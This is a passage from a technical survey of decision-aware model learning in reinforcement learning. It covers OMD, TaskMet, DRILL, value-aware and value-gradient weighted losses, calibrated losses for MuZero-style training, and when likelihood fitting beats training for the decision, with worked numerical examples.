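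If such an agent learned as quickly and reached the same return, the OMD model would be unnecessary on this task. If OMD learned faster, the reason might still be something other than knowledge of the dynamics. Wei and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Gehring and colleagues, who found that training through a built-in planner can speed up gradient descent, depending on the initial value estimates. They also describe TreeQN, a 2018 network that performs a short look-ahead search inside its layers. TreeQN beat the model-free method DQN on all but one of the Atari games tested, but searching deeper made no visible difference on those games. Its advantage there may therefore come from the network's structure rather than from looking further ahead.

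In the extreme, an OMD model can store only values. In the earlier environment, an agent in state A can stay, which is worth 10, or gamble, which is worth 5.5, while state B is worth nothing. A model could predict that every action leads to B, with a reward of 10 for staying, 5.5 for gambling and 0 for any action in B. This model is $Q^*$-equivalent, and its reward output is a copy of $Q^*$. The outer loss does not favor the true dynamics over this model.

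The cart-pole model may not have gone that far, because its predicted states may also carry information. But they do so only through the values the Q-network assigns to them, and the Q-network has no real data on impossible positions. The two networks may therefore have learned a code that only they share. Freezing the model and training a new Q-network on it would test this, since an accurate model would work equally well with any Q-network, while one that relies on a shared code might not.

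*Inverting the Bellman Equation (2026)* examines when an agent's $Q$ values, policy and rewards determine the dynamics. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads to state B, worth 10, with unknown probability $p$, and otherwise to state C, worth 0. If the action's $Q$ value is 2.7 and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $2.7 = 0.9 \times 10p$, so $p = 0.3$. With three possible next states, there are two unknown probabilities, and finding both requires a second task with different values. In general, the number of tasks needed is one less than the number of states, provided the tasks differ enough. The paper argues that training on diverse rewards therefore stores the dynamics implicitly in the values. Cart-pole has a single reward and a continuum of states, so its $Q$ values leave the dynamics almost entirely undetermined.

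### Training the loss function instead

One successor keeps the real-data objective but prevents the model from drifting into impossible predictions. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TaskMet*, go back to fitting the model to observed next states and use the outer loss only to decide how much each error counts. The model minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s' - f_\theta(s,a))^\top \Lambda\,(s' - f_\theta(s,a))\big],$$

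where $\Lambda$ is a learned matrix that weights the components of the error and, if needed, their combinations. It can also vary with the state. A correct prediction has zero loss under any such matrix, so a network that can predict perfectly has no incentive to do otherwise. The gradient now runs from the outer loss through the Q-network and the model to $\Lambda$, which requires the implicit function theorem twice.

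Bansal and colleagues built on Nikishin and colleagues' code and repeated the cart-pole experiments with ten seeds. Maximum likelihood again did worst at every number of distractors. TaskMet did better than OMD in all cases, and its matrix gave the highest weight to the pole's angle. With three hidden units and no distractors, TaskMet got a higher return than both other methods and had a lower prediction error than OMD.

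These experiments confirm that the original result is repeatable, but they reuse the original code, so they aren't an independent test. The lead over OMD is less certain because, for the distractor experiments, Bansal and colleagues tried six settings of their method and reported the best one for each experiment, while OMD kept its published settings. They also warn that bad gradients can make the matrix collapse, after which the predictions don't recover. Still, the results suggest that a small model can be useful without giving up realistic predictions, and that OMD's enormous errors were a by-product of its objective and didn't contribute to its success.

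### Video models for training robots

Nikishin and colleagues expected their approach to be most valuable for camera images, where no model captures everything. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, applied the idea to video models with more than a billion parameters. A robot's policy is trained inside video that such a model generates, which reduces the training time needed in a simulator or on a real robot. The policy receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the object in the drawer".

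DRILL first updates the policy once on imagined attempts, making those that score above their group's average more likely. It then uses 30 simulator episodes to estimate which changes to the updated policy would make it more successful, and differentiates back through the update to train the video model. As in OMD, the model learns to change the policy in the same direction as real experience would. On two tasks small enough for the exact gradient to be computed, DRILL's approximate gradient had a cosine similarity to it of 0.74 and 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement).

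Kang and colleagues compared DRILL with a model-free agent that had the same number of simulator episodes, a kind of control that the cart-pole experiments lacked. The table shows averages over five simulated manipulation benchmarks, each with five seeds.

| Method | Success rate | Pixel error ($\times 10^{-3}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent, same simulator episodes | 25.5% | – |
| WMPO (video model trained on pixel error) | 59.4% | 8.4 |
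| RLVR-World (further training for correct predictions) | 64.7% | 7.2 |
| DRILL, weighted errors only | 69.6% | 9.3 |
| DRILL, full method | 72.5% | 9.8 |
| DRILL, full method, starting from RLVR-World | 75.5% | 8.6 |

Even the ordinary video model more than doubled the model-free agent's success rate, so the video models provided a benefit that a few simulator episodes could not. Part of that benefit may come from extra data, since the video models had also trained on recorded demonstrations.

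Accuracy still mattered. RLVR-World had the lowest pixel error and beat WMPO, and the best policy came from a model that first learned to predict well and was then trained for return. DRILL's pixel error was only 17% higher than WMPO's, so its predictions stayed close to reality, whereas the one-unit OMD model had nine times the error of the model it was compared with. A network that starts as a good predictor and changes only a little is much easier to regard as a model of the world.

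Kang and colleagues also measured the angle between the direction that reduces pixel error and the direction that raises the policy's success. For WMPO's model the two were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.42, so a further small step towards accurate pixels would tend to lower success. Training WMPO for longer raised its success on one benchmark from 64.2% to only 65.1%, while DRILL reached 81.3%.

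The advantage grew with model size, from 7.9 percentage points at 300 million parameters to 16.4 at 7 billion. It should have shrunk if small networks were the whole problem. Video contains so much detail that even a 7-billion-parameter model may use most of its capacity on things that don't affect the task.

All of these results come from simulators, where running 30 extra episodes per update is easy. On a physical robot, those episodes could be slow or unsafe. One variant of DRILL needs no extra episodes. It multiplies each pixel error by a weight that depends on how often the policy visits the situation, how much better or worse than average the action was, and how reliable the model is there. This weighting alone produced 10.2 points of the full method's 13.1-point gain over WMPO.

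## Weighting prediction errors by their effect on value

Most of DRILL's gain came from weighting the model's errors, which doesn't require differentiating through the policy's training. Methods developed since 2017 take a similar shortcut. They score each prediction by how much its error distorts the value of the next state, using the value function that the planner computes anyway.

### The worst value function in a class

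A background planner uses its transition model for one purpose, which is to compute the expected value of the next state in a Bellman update. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximum likelihood is overkill because it ignores this. They train the model on the quantity that enters the update. If the value function $V$ were known, the loss would be

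$$L_V(\hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\Big(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big)^2\Big],$$

averaged over the recorded states and actions. A model with zero loss gives the same Bellman updates of $V$ as the environment.

The agent can't compute the first sum, but it can substitute the value of the next state it observed. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the model's expected value is $c$. The average squared error is $\tfrac12(10-c)^2 + \tfrac12 c^2 = 25 + (c-5)^2$. The randomness adds 25 to the loss, but the loss is still smallest at $c = 5$, the true expected value.

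The agent doesn't know $V$ either, so Farahmand and colleagues choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the planner might use, and minimise the error for the worst of them:

$$L_{\mathcal F}(\hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\max_{V \in \mathcal{F}} \Big(\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big)^2\Big].$$

What this loss measures depends on the class.

- If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss.
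- If it contains weighted sums of fixed features, with a limit on the norm of the weights, the loss is proportional to the squared distance between the true and the predicted average features. The model then has to predict only those averages.
- If it contains every function between −1 and 1, the loss is the square of $\sum_{s'}|P - \hat P|$, the same measure of error as in the simulation lemma.
- If it contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, the maximum is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, trace this result to a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues.

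In the last case, the method may change little. If the environment and the model are both deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted and actual next states, and its square is the ordinary squared error. The worst-case loss can ignore irrelevant errors only if the class excludes value functions that depend on them. A class of neural networks excludes very little, and finding the worst function in it is also a difficult optimisation problem. Farahmand and colleagues derived the gradient for weighted sums of features, where the problem is tractable.

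A good likelihood fit also keeps the value-aware loss small, but the guarantee is loose. For any class of value functions, the error in expected next value is at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ times the largest value. With a divergence of 0.02 and values up to 100, this bound is 20, even when the value function is constant and the true error is 0.

### Refitting the model to the current values

Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018) removes the worst case. Many planners compute values in rounds, starting from the immediate rewards and applying one Bellman update after another. To compute round $k+1$ correctly, the planner only needs a model that gives the right expected next value for $V_k$, the estimate from the previous round. The iterative method therefore fits the model for $V_k$, performs one update to get $V_{k+1}$, refits the model for $V_{k+1}$, and so on. Because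 the model only has to be accurate for one function at a time, a smaller model class may be enough.

Farahmand proved that, for a fixed value function, the loss of the fitted model approaches the lowest loss in the model class as data accumulate. He also bounded the effect on the policy. If the error in expected next value has a root mean square of at most $e$ in every round, and the planner makes no other errors, then after many rounds the policy's average loss of return is at most

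$$\frac{2\gamma^2 C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, e,$$

where $C$ is at least 1 and grows as the data become less representative of the states that policies might reach. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, this is about $19{,}600e$. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of only 0.005 already allows a loss of 98 out of 100.

The bound is therefore no more reassuring in practice than the simulation lemma. It mainly shows that training should minimise the error in expected next value. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the model class is convex, meaning that any mixture of two models in the class is also in it. Training a neural network satisfies neither condition in general. Farahmand's paper contains no experiments.

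### Why it disappointed in practice

Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues (2020) tried the iterative loss with neural networks in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, combining it with methods that train a policy and a value function together. They found the combination hard to get working, and maximum likelihood often performed better and needed less computation. They concluded that in continuous environments, learning a value-aware model does not ensure better performance, despite the theoretical guarantees.

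Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to how the loss behaves during training. For a deterministic model that predicts $\hat s$ when the next state is $s'$, the loss is $(V(\hat s) - V(s'))^2$, and training moves the prediction according to the derivative

$$2\,\big(V(\hat s) - V(s')\big)\,\nabla V(\hat s).$$

Weighting prediction errors by their effect on value depends on the value function and its slope at the predicted state. But the value network has learned only from states that occur, so its output is meaningless when the predicted state is impossible.

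Suppose states lie between 0 and 1, and the actual next state is 0.5, with a value of 20. A randomly initialised model might predict a state of 5, where the value network also happens to output 20. The loss is zero, so training doesn't change the prediction, and for now the planner's update is correct. The planner then revises its values, and the value of 0.5 rises to 22. No data constrain the network's output at 5, which might change to −40. The model's error in value is now 62. Training then adjusts the prediction along the slope of the value network at 5, which may well move it further from the real states. If the network is flat there, the model can't recover.

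Voelcker and colleagues observed this failure on the pendulum task. To study the loss by itself, they trained a value function with soft actor-critic, without a model, and saved it every 200 environment steps. They then trained models on transitions from across the state space, switching to the next saved value function in the loss every 1,000 training steps. Each model was either linear or a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, and they repeated each experiment eight times.

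The linear model can't represent the pendulum's dynamics, so it is misspecified. With this model, the iterative loss worked as intended and led to a smaller error in value than squared error did. With the network, the iterative loss worked only for the first value function and diverged rapidly after the value function changed. The network had found a minimum of the loss outside the states that the pendulum can reach. It was flexible enough to have predicted the pendulum well, but also flexible enough to match the values with unreachable states, which the linear model was too rigid to do.

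Adding a small amount of ordinary squared error to the loss prevents the most severe form of this problem. With a weight of 0.01 on squared error, the iterative method learned to swing up the pendulum, but it still failed to keep the pole up in cart-pole, where maximum likelihood succeeded. *VIPer*, a 2022 workshop paper, instead proposes fitting the model to account for the sequence of value functions that an improving agent passes through, so that the model generalises better to the next value function. Its supporting theory covers only tables and linear functions.

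### From the value function to its slope

Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, the value-gradient weighted model loss or VaGraM, avoids evaluating $V$ at the predicted state. If the prediction is close to the actual next state, a straight-line approximation around the actual state is enough:

$$V(\hat s) \approx V(s') + \nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s - s').$$

Substituting this into the loss removes $V(s')$ and leaves

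$$\big(\nabla V(s')^\top(\hat s - s')\big)^2.$$

The slope now comes from a recorded state, where the value network has data.

This loss is still unsafe, because errors in different components can cancel out. For example, a simplified value function for cart-pole is $V = 60 - 1000\theta^2 - x^2$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle in radians and $x$ is the cart's position. At $\theta = 0.05$ and $x = 1$, the slope is −100 in the angle and −2 in the position. A prediction that is off by −0.02 in the angle and by 1 in the position has a loss of $(2 - 2)^2 = 0$. The loss is also zero for a prediction that is off by −2 radians and 100 units, even though the straight-line approximation is useless at such distances.

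To prevent this, Voelcker and colleagues replace the square of the sum with a sum of squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that, for a state with $n$ components,

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(\hat s_j - s'_j)\Big)^2 \le n \sum_{j=1}^n \Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}\Big)^2 (\hat s_j - s'_j)^2.$$

The factor $n$ is the same for every model, so training can omit it. The loss is then a squared error with each component weighted by the squared slope of the value function. With this loss, the two predictions above have losses of $4 + 4 = 8$ and $40{,}000 + 40{,}000 = 80{,}000$.

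We can apply this to the two cart-pole models from the beginning, one with an error of 0.05 radians in the pole's angle and the other with an error of 0.1 units in the cart's position.

| Model | Squared error | Squared slope | VaGraM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the angle | 0.0025 | 10,000 | 25 |
| Wrong about the position | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |

The VaGraM loss reverses the ranking and is 625 times higher for the model that is wrong about the angle. A distractor has no weight once the value function no longer depends on it. The weights also vary between transitions, so unlike a single set of relevance weights, they can reflect that an input matters in some states and not in others.

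As with TaskMet, VaGraM's loss does not push a model with enough capacity towards predicting impossible states. But it also rules out many models that would give the right values, because it penalises errors even when they cancel out.

The slope is also zero at the top of the value function. In the example, the angle has a weight of 0 when the pole is upright ($\theta = 0$), although an error of 0.05 there would lower the value by 2.5. Voelcker and colleagues report that a slope of exactly zero is rare in practice. They tried adding a term for the curvature of the value function, but it made performance worse because the right size for the term was hard to estimate.

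### Hopper with small networks and distractors

For the main experiments, Voelcker and colleagues replaced MBPO's likelihood loss with VaGraM. They ran each setting 16 times on Hopper, a one-legged robot. With networks of the usual size (four hidden layers of 200 units), the two losses led to about the same return. Model-free soft actor-critic reached a return of about 3,200.

They then reduced the hidden layers to 64 units each. With three such layers, the agent with the likelihood model performed worse, and with two it couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly. VaGraM's return stayed close to its original level in both settings.

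Part of this advantage arises because the likelihood networks also learned a variance for each prediction, while VaGraM's networks predicted only the next state. Voelcker and colleagues also trained networks without variances on plain squared error. These did much better than the likelihood networks at small sizes, although they became unstable in longer training. VaGraM still did better than either. The comparison with squared error is the fairer test of value weighting, and VaGraM's advantage there is smaller than the collapse of the likelihood model suggests.

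In the other series, they added distractors that follow a fixed but complicated rule. At each step, the distractors change by the sine of a random combination of their current values, and they return to their starting point when they get too large. Unlike the random noise that Nikishin and colleagues added to cart-pole, these distractors are predictable in principle, so a likelihood model can use up capacity on predicting them.

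| Distractors | Likelihood model | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | close to the return without distractors | close to the return without distractors |
| 15 | much lower | clearly ahead of likelihood |
| 20 | cannot reliably stay upright | cannot reliably stay upright |

Here the lack of a learned variance doesn't explain VaGraM's lead, because networks trained on squared error did no better than the likelihood networks and got almost no reward with many distractors. The failure with 20 distractors points to a limit of VaGraM, whose weights are only as good as its value function. Voelcker and colleagues think the value network could no longer distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones with the data available. If so, the planner had bad values as well as a badly weighted model.

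The model and the value function also depend on each other early in training, when both are poor. Voelcker and colleagues therefore trained the value function only on real transitions at first, then raised the share of predicted transitions to 95% over 40,000 environment steps. They made the same change to the likelihood agent, and its return did not fall.

On standard tasks without distractors or small networks, VaGraM has no clear advantage. A bug affected the original results for these tasks. In the corrected results, averaged over eight runs, VaGraM matches MBPO on HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker but is unstable on the four-legged Ant. On Ant, the slope of the value function varies so much between states that a few transitions can dominate the loss, even after the largest slopes are clipped. Normalising the value network fixed the instability on Ant but lowered returns on HalfCheetah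 and Walker.

The experiments also show why the weights have to differ between components. Voelcker and colleagues tested a simpler scheme that gives each transition a single weight according to its value, and it couldn't even solve the pendulum task.

### The loss used by MuZero

The game-playing program MuZero also trains its model through values, but differently. It encodes the observation as a list of numbers, called the latent state, and its model predicts the next latent state. The original loss does not compare this prediction with the encoding of the next observation.

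In a later paper, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, wrote the value part of this loss and the iterative value-aware loss as one formula. Starting from a recorded state $s_t$, the model predicts $m$ steps ahead using the recorded actions, and arrives at $\hat s_{t+m}$. The loss is

$$\Big(V(\hat s_{t+m}) - \big[r_{t+m} + \dots + \gamma^{b-1} r_{t+m+b-1} + \gamma^b V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+m+b})\big]\Big)^2,$$

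where the rewards and the later state come from the recording, and $V_{\text{old}}$ is a slowly changing copy of the value network.

With $b = 0$, the target is the value of the state the agent actually reached, as in Farahmand's iterative method, and the loss trains only the model. MuZero sets both $m$ and $b$ to at least 1. Its target then includes real rewards, so the loss can train the model and the value network together. With $m = 0$, the formula doesn't involve the model, and the loss is that of an ordinary model-free method.

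Training the model and the value network together reduces the risk of meaningless values for predicted states. MuZero's value network learns from the latent states its model predicts as well as from encoded observations.

### A loss with the wrong minimum

Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if minimising it gives a correct solution whenever the model class contains one. They prove that the value-aware losses, as normally used, are not calibrated when the model is stochastic, meaning that it samples its predictions from a learned distribution. Minimising these losses can therefore give an incorrect solution even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true dynamics.

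Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The expected value is 7. The model predicts the better state with probability $q$. In each training step, we draw one prediction from the model and compare its value with that of a recorded outcome. The squared error is 100 if they differ and 0 if they agree, so the expected loss is

$$100\,\big[\,0.3q + 0.7(1-q)\,\big] = 70 - 40q.$$

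The true model, with $q = 0.7$, has a loss of 42, but the loss is lowest at $q = 1$, where it is 30. The trained model therefore predicts the better state with certainty, just as the best strategy for guessing flips of a biased coin is to name the likelier side every time. This gives an expected value of 10, so a planner using the model would turn down a certain 8 for an action that is really worth 7.

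In general, the expected loss for one recorded state and action is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V] - \mathbb{E}_P[V]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V) + \mathrm{Var}_P(V).$$

The first term is the error the loss is supposed to measure. The middle term penalises the model for predicting a range of values, even if that range is correct. The last term is the unavoidable randomness of the environment, which is the same for every model.

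Averaging over $k$ draws from the model reduces the bias by dividing the middle term by $k$. With four draws, the minimum in the example is at $q = 0.77$, and the expected value is 7.7. Voelcker and colleagues' correction, calibrated value-aware model learning, removes the rest of the bias by estimating the variance from the draws and subtracting its contribution, which moves the minimum to $q = 0.7$. The correction requires at least two draws from the model for the same state and action. An agent usually can't get a second outcome from the environment, but it can sample its own model repeatedly.

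MuZero's version also distorts the value network. If a perfect model draws its predictions independently of the recorded outcomes, the recorded outcome is still the worse state 30% of the time when the model draws the better one. In those cases, the loss pulls the better state's value towards 0. The average target is 7 for both states, so the value network learns 7 for each instead of 10 and 0. Subtracting the variance does not fix this, because the corrected loss only requires the values to average 7 over the model's predictions, and values of 7 and 7 satisfy that as well as 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary model-free or model-based update.

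Neither problem arises with a deterministic model, because its predictions have no variance. Most systems of this kind, including the original MuZero, use one. Such a model can be sufficient even if the environment is random. If the states form a continuum and values change smoothly across it, some state is worth exactly 7, and the model can predict that state every time. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic model exists under these conditions, but they do not prove that training will find it.

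Many newer systems add an auxiliary loss that compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the real next observation. This makes it harder to find a model that predicts values correctly, because a deterministic model then tends to predict the average of the possible next states, which may have the wrong value. In the simplified cart-pole with $x = 0$, a pole that ends up at an angle of 0.1 or −0.1 is worth 50 either way, but the average angle is 0, which is worth 60. The auxiliary loss and the value loss agree only if the value function is linear in the latent state.

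### What the correction changes

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the correction on random environments with 50 states, where the agent could move from each state to ten others. They used models of limited rank and measured the error in the values of a fixed policy, averaged over 1,000 environments for each setting. In nearly deterministic environments, the correction made no difference to the iterative loss. With more randomness, the corrected iterative loss reliably gave more accurate values than the uncorrected losses or a model fitted by KL divergence. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random.

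They then trained agents on seven difficult simulated tasks, three with a humanoid robot and four with a robot dog, with at least 20 runs per task. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved the agents that used stochastic models and a MuZero-style loss. It helped less with the iterative loss, and it had little effect on the dog tasks with either loss.

Better models probably did not cause this improvement. With the iterative loss, the correction made the models' predictions more varied, as expected from the theory, but barely changed the error in predicted value. With the MuZero-style loss, the variety of the predictions stayed about the same. Voelcker and colleagues suspect that the correction helped mainly by improving the training of the value function.

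Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic. This may be because a spread of predictions makes it harder for the planner to exploit a particular error. On the humanoid tasks, the best agents used a deterministic model with the iterative loss.

The iterative loss did notably better than in 2020 and 2022, matching or beating the MuZero-style loss and remaining stable. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the latent states and the auxiliary loss, which the earlier tests lacked. On the humanoid tasks, agents failed completely without the auxiliary loss, and agents trained with only the auxiliary loss and no value-aware loss also made no progress. At least on these tasks, the model had to predict the next state in some form and also get its value right.

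### Policy gradients, longer predictions and text

Some planners use the model to estimate the policy gradient, so the error that matters for them is the error in that gradient. Voelcker and colleagues' two papers describe two methods from 2020 that target this error. D'Oro and colleagues keep the likelihood loss but give more weight to transitions that affect the policy gradient more. Abachi and colleagues train the model so that the gradient computed with it matches the gradient in the real environment. D'Oro's weights apply to whole transitions, so they can't give the angle of the pole more weight than a distractor in the same state. In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues wrote that neither method had shown strong results outside toy problems. DRILL has since achieved such results with a similar weighting.

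VaGraM's weights can also be combined with training on longer predictions. Brunzema and colleagues, who trained networks on the networks' own 40-step predictions, point out that each step's error in their loss can be multiplied by the size of the local value gradient. This would address a weakness of VaGraM, which derives its weights for one-step predictions even though MBPO also uses predictions several steps ahead.

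A related approach has reached agents that work with text, such as language models that use software tools. The next observation may then be a long document, most of which has no bearing on what the agent should do. *Model What Matters* (2026) first selects the part $z_{t+1}$ of the next observation that matters for decisions and then weights it by a factor $w_t$. The loss is

$$-\frac{\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}{\sum_t |z_{t+1}|},$$

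where $h_t$ is the history of the interaction and $|z_{t+1}|$ is the length of the selected text. Training adds this loss to the usual reinforcement learning loss. If a tool returns 500 words and the selection keeps 20, the model gets no credit for predicting the other 480.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that much recent work on large generative models has rediscovered the conflict between accuracy and usefulness without drawing on these earlier answers. The paper proposes that evaluators of such models should first declare a "decision contract" stating the policies, value functions and outcomes for which the model must be accurate.

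## When accurate prediction is the better aim

Decision-aware training helped most when the model was small or the state contained many distractors. On Hopper, with networks of the usual size, it did no better than a likelihood fit. Under some conditions, a likelihood fit leads to better decisions than decision-aware training.

### Fitting first when the class contains the truth

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared the two ways of training in a simpler setting than reinforcement learning. A decision maker chooses $w$, such as how much stock to order, before learning $z$, such as the demand. The cost $c(w,z)$ is a known function. The distribution of $z$ is unknown, but the decision maker has $n$ independent observations of it and a class of distributions with adjustable parameters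 $\theta$. There are three ways to proceed:

- Estimate-then-optimize fits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood and then picks the best decision for the fitted distribution.
- Integrated estimation-optimization picks the $\theta$ whose best decision would have cost least on the observed data. This is the counterpart of choosing a model by its return.
- Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision that would have cost least on the observed data.

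Regret is the difference between the expected cost of the chosen decision and the lowest possible expected cost. If the model class contains the true distribution, all three regrets shrink in proportion to $1/n$. With enough data, fitting first does best and the method without a model does worst. This ranking holds for the whole distribution of regrets, so fitting first is also the least likely to produce a very large regret. Fitting first does best because regret near the best decision is roughly proportional to the squared error in the parameters, and in large samples maximum likelihood estimates the parameters with the lowest possible variance.

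If the class is misspecified, the order reverses. The regret of the method without a model still shrinks to zero, while the other two regrets converge to constants. The constant for fitting first is at least as large as the one for integrated estimation-optimization.

A shop with a single product illustrates both results. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 5, as in Elmachtoub and colleagues' tests. Demand follows a Gaussian with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The best order is 0.97 above the mean, a level that demand exceeds one time in six. Fitting first means averaging the recorded demands and adding 0.97. The integrated method orders the amount that five-sixths of the recorded demands fall below. This amount depends mostly on a few high observations, so its variance and expected regret are both 2.2 times as large as when fitting first.

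### How wrong the class can be

Now suppose the shop assumes a standard deviation of 1.1. If it fits the model first, it orders about 0.1 too much, however many observations it has. The integrated method compensates by choosing a mean that is 0.1 too low, so its order is still right on average. The table gives the expected regret in each case, using the large-sample approximation. The lowest possible cost is 1.5.

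| Observations | Fit first, correct spread | Fit first, spread 10% too large | Train for the decision, either spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Although the model class is misspecified, fitting the model first does better until there are about 130 observations. If the assumed spread were only 1% too large, fitting first would do better until there were about 13,000.

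Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*. They let the distance between the truth and the model class shrink as data accumulate, and compare it with sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Fitting first does best if the distance shrinks faster than the noise, and worst if it shrinks more slowly. If both shrink at the same rate, fitting first has the lowest variance but the largest bias, and the best method depends on the problem. The kind of misspecification also matters, because some errors in the model hardly change the decision.

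*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows in a finite-sample analysis that fitting first can still produce fewer very large regrets when the model class is nearly right. The earlier theorems had implied that fitting first falls behind as soon as the class is misspecified at all. In 2023 experiments on a shop with five products, Elmachtoub and colleagues moved the assumed standard deviations in steps from the correct value of 1 towards wrong values between 1 and 5. Fitting first did best near the correct value and gradually fell behind as the assumption got worse.

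These theorems don't apply directly to an agent with a neural network, because they assume independent observations and a smooth problem with a unique solution. The main theorem also implies that the model has no more parameters than the decision has components, which excludes large networks. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward only for the action it took, while the shop can calculate what any order would have cost. The agent's estimates of return are therefore noisier, which probably favours fitting first even more.

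The 2013 results of Joseph and colleagues fit this pattern. In cart-pole with a weak wind, where the model class was almost right, the model fit by likelihood performed slightly better than the model chosen for its return. A likelihood fit to the relevant transitions also performed better in mountain car when there was little data.

However, greater accuracy doesn't always increase the return much. Wei and colleagues cite 2023 work by Palenicek and colleagues on the diminishing contribution of model accuracy to a policy's performance. This weakens the case for making a good model more accurate, but it doesn't favour decision-aware training either. If the model's remaining errors hardly affect the return, using a different loss to redistribute them won't help much. Likelihood training is then the simpler choice, since it doesn't require a value function.

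### More than one task

An accurate model is more useful to an agent that will have several tasks. In the earlier environment with states A and B, a model could store $Q^*$ in its reward predictions, wrongly predict that every action leads to B, which is worth nothing, and still lead to perfect decisions for the original reward. Suppose the reward changes so that in A the agent earns 2 for staying and 3 for gambling. We give the planner the new reward function and keep the learned transitions. Since the model predicts that both actions lead to B, the planner compares only 2 with 3 and gambles. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always gambling in A is worth $3/(1-0.45) \approx 5.5$ and always staying is worth 20, so a planner with accurate transitions would stay.

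The set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the agent has to evaluate more policies and value functions, so fewer errors are harmless in a model that must serve many rewards. But a small model may be unable to predict everything accurately, and then some compromise is necessary. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) notes that many different models lead to equally high returns for a single reward, and its method picks one that also works well for other rewards. The training objective combines the return for the current reward with the average return over a range of rewards that the agent may face later. The engineer only has to specify the limits of that range. The paper proves that this can do better than either maximum likelihood or training for a single reward, and tests the method on a synthetic environment, a cancer simulator and hospital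 data on treating low blood pressure.

The method works only if the engineer can say in advance how the reward might change, which would be difficult for a household robot. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that such an agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions instead of learning a separate model for every task. The purpose of a model still determines what it should capture, so Zhu doesn't conclude that it must reproduce every detail.

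The environment's rules can also change, and then an agent needs new data as well as a general-purpose model. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) altered gridworlds after agents had learned them. Dreamer, which learns to predict its observations, adapted faster than PPO, a model-free method, both when a different key opened the door and when harmless lava became dangerous. But when dangerous lava became safe and opened up a shortcut, Dreamer never found it. An agent that has learned to avoid lava collects no data that would correct its model. These results are averages over only three runs.

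### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that an agent can't avoid learning an accurate model if it has to be good at many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can observe the state and reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

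$$\big|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent is given goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and its choices reveal the probabilities of state transitions. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.3, and the agent will try it 100 times. The agent can aim to reach the state either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent aims for more than $k$ when $k$ is 10 and at most $k$ when $k$ is 50. It switches when $k$ is about 30, which shows that the probability is about 0.3.

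For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the bound is 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. If the agent succeeds only half as often as possible, the bound at depth 101 rises to 0.10. But for a rare transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the transition can happen. The theorem therefore guarantees much less accuracy than the simulation lemma requires when the horizon is long.

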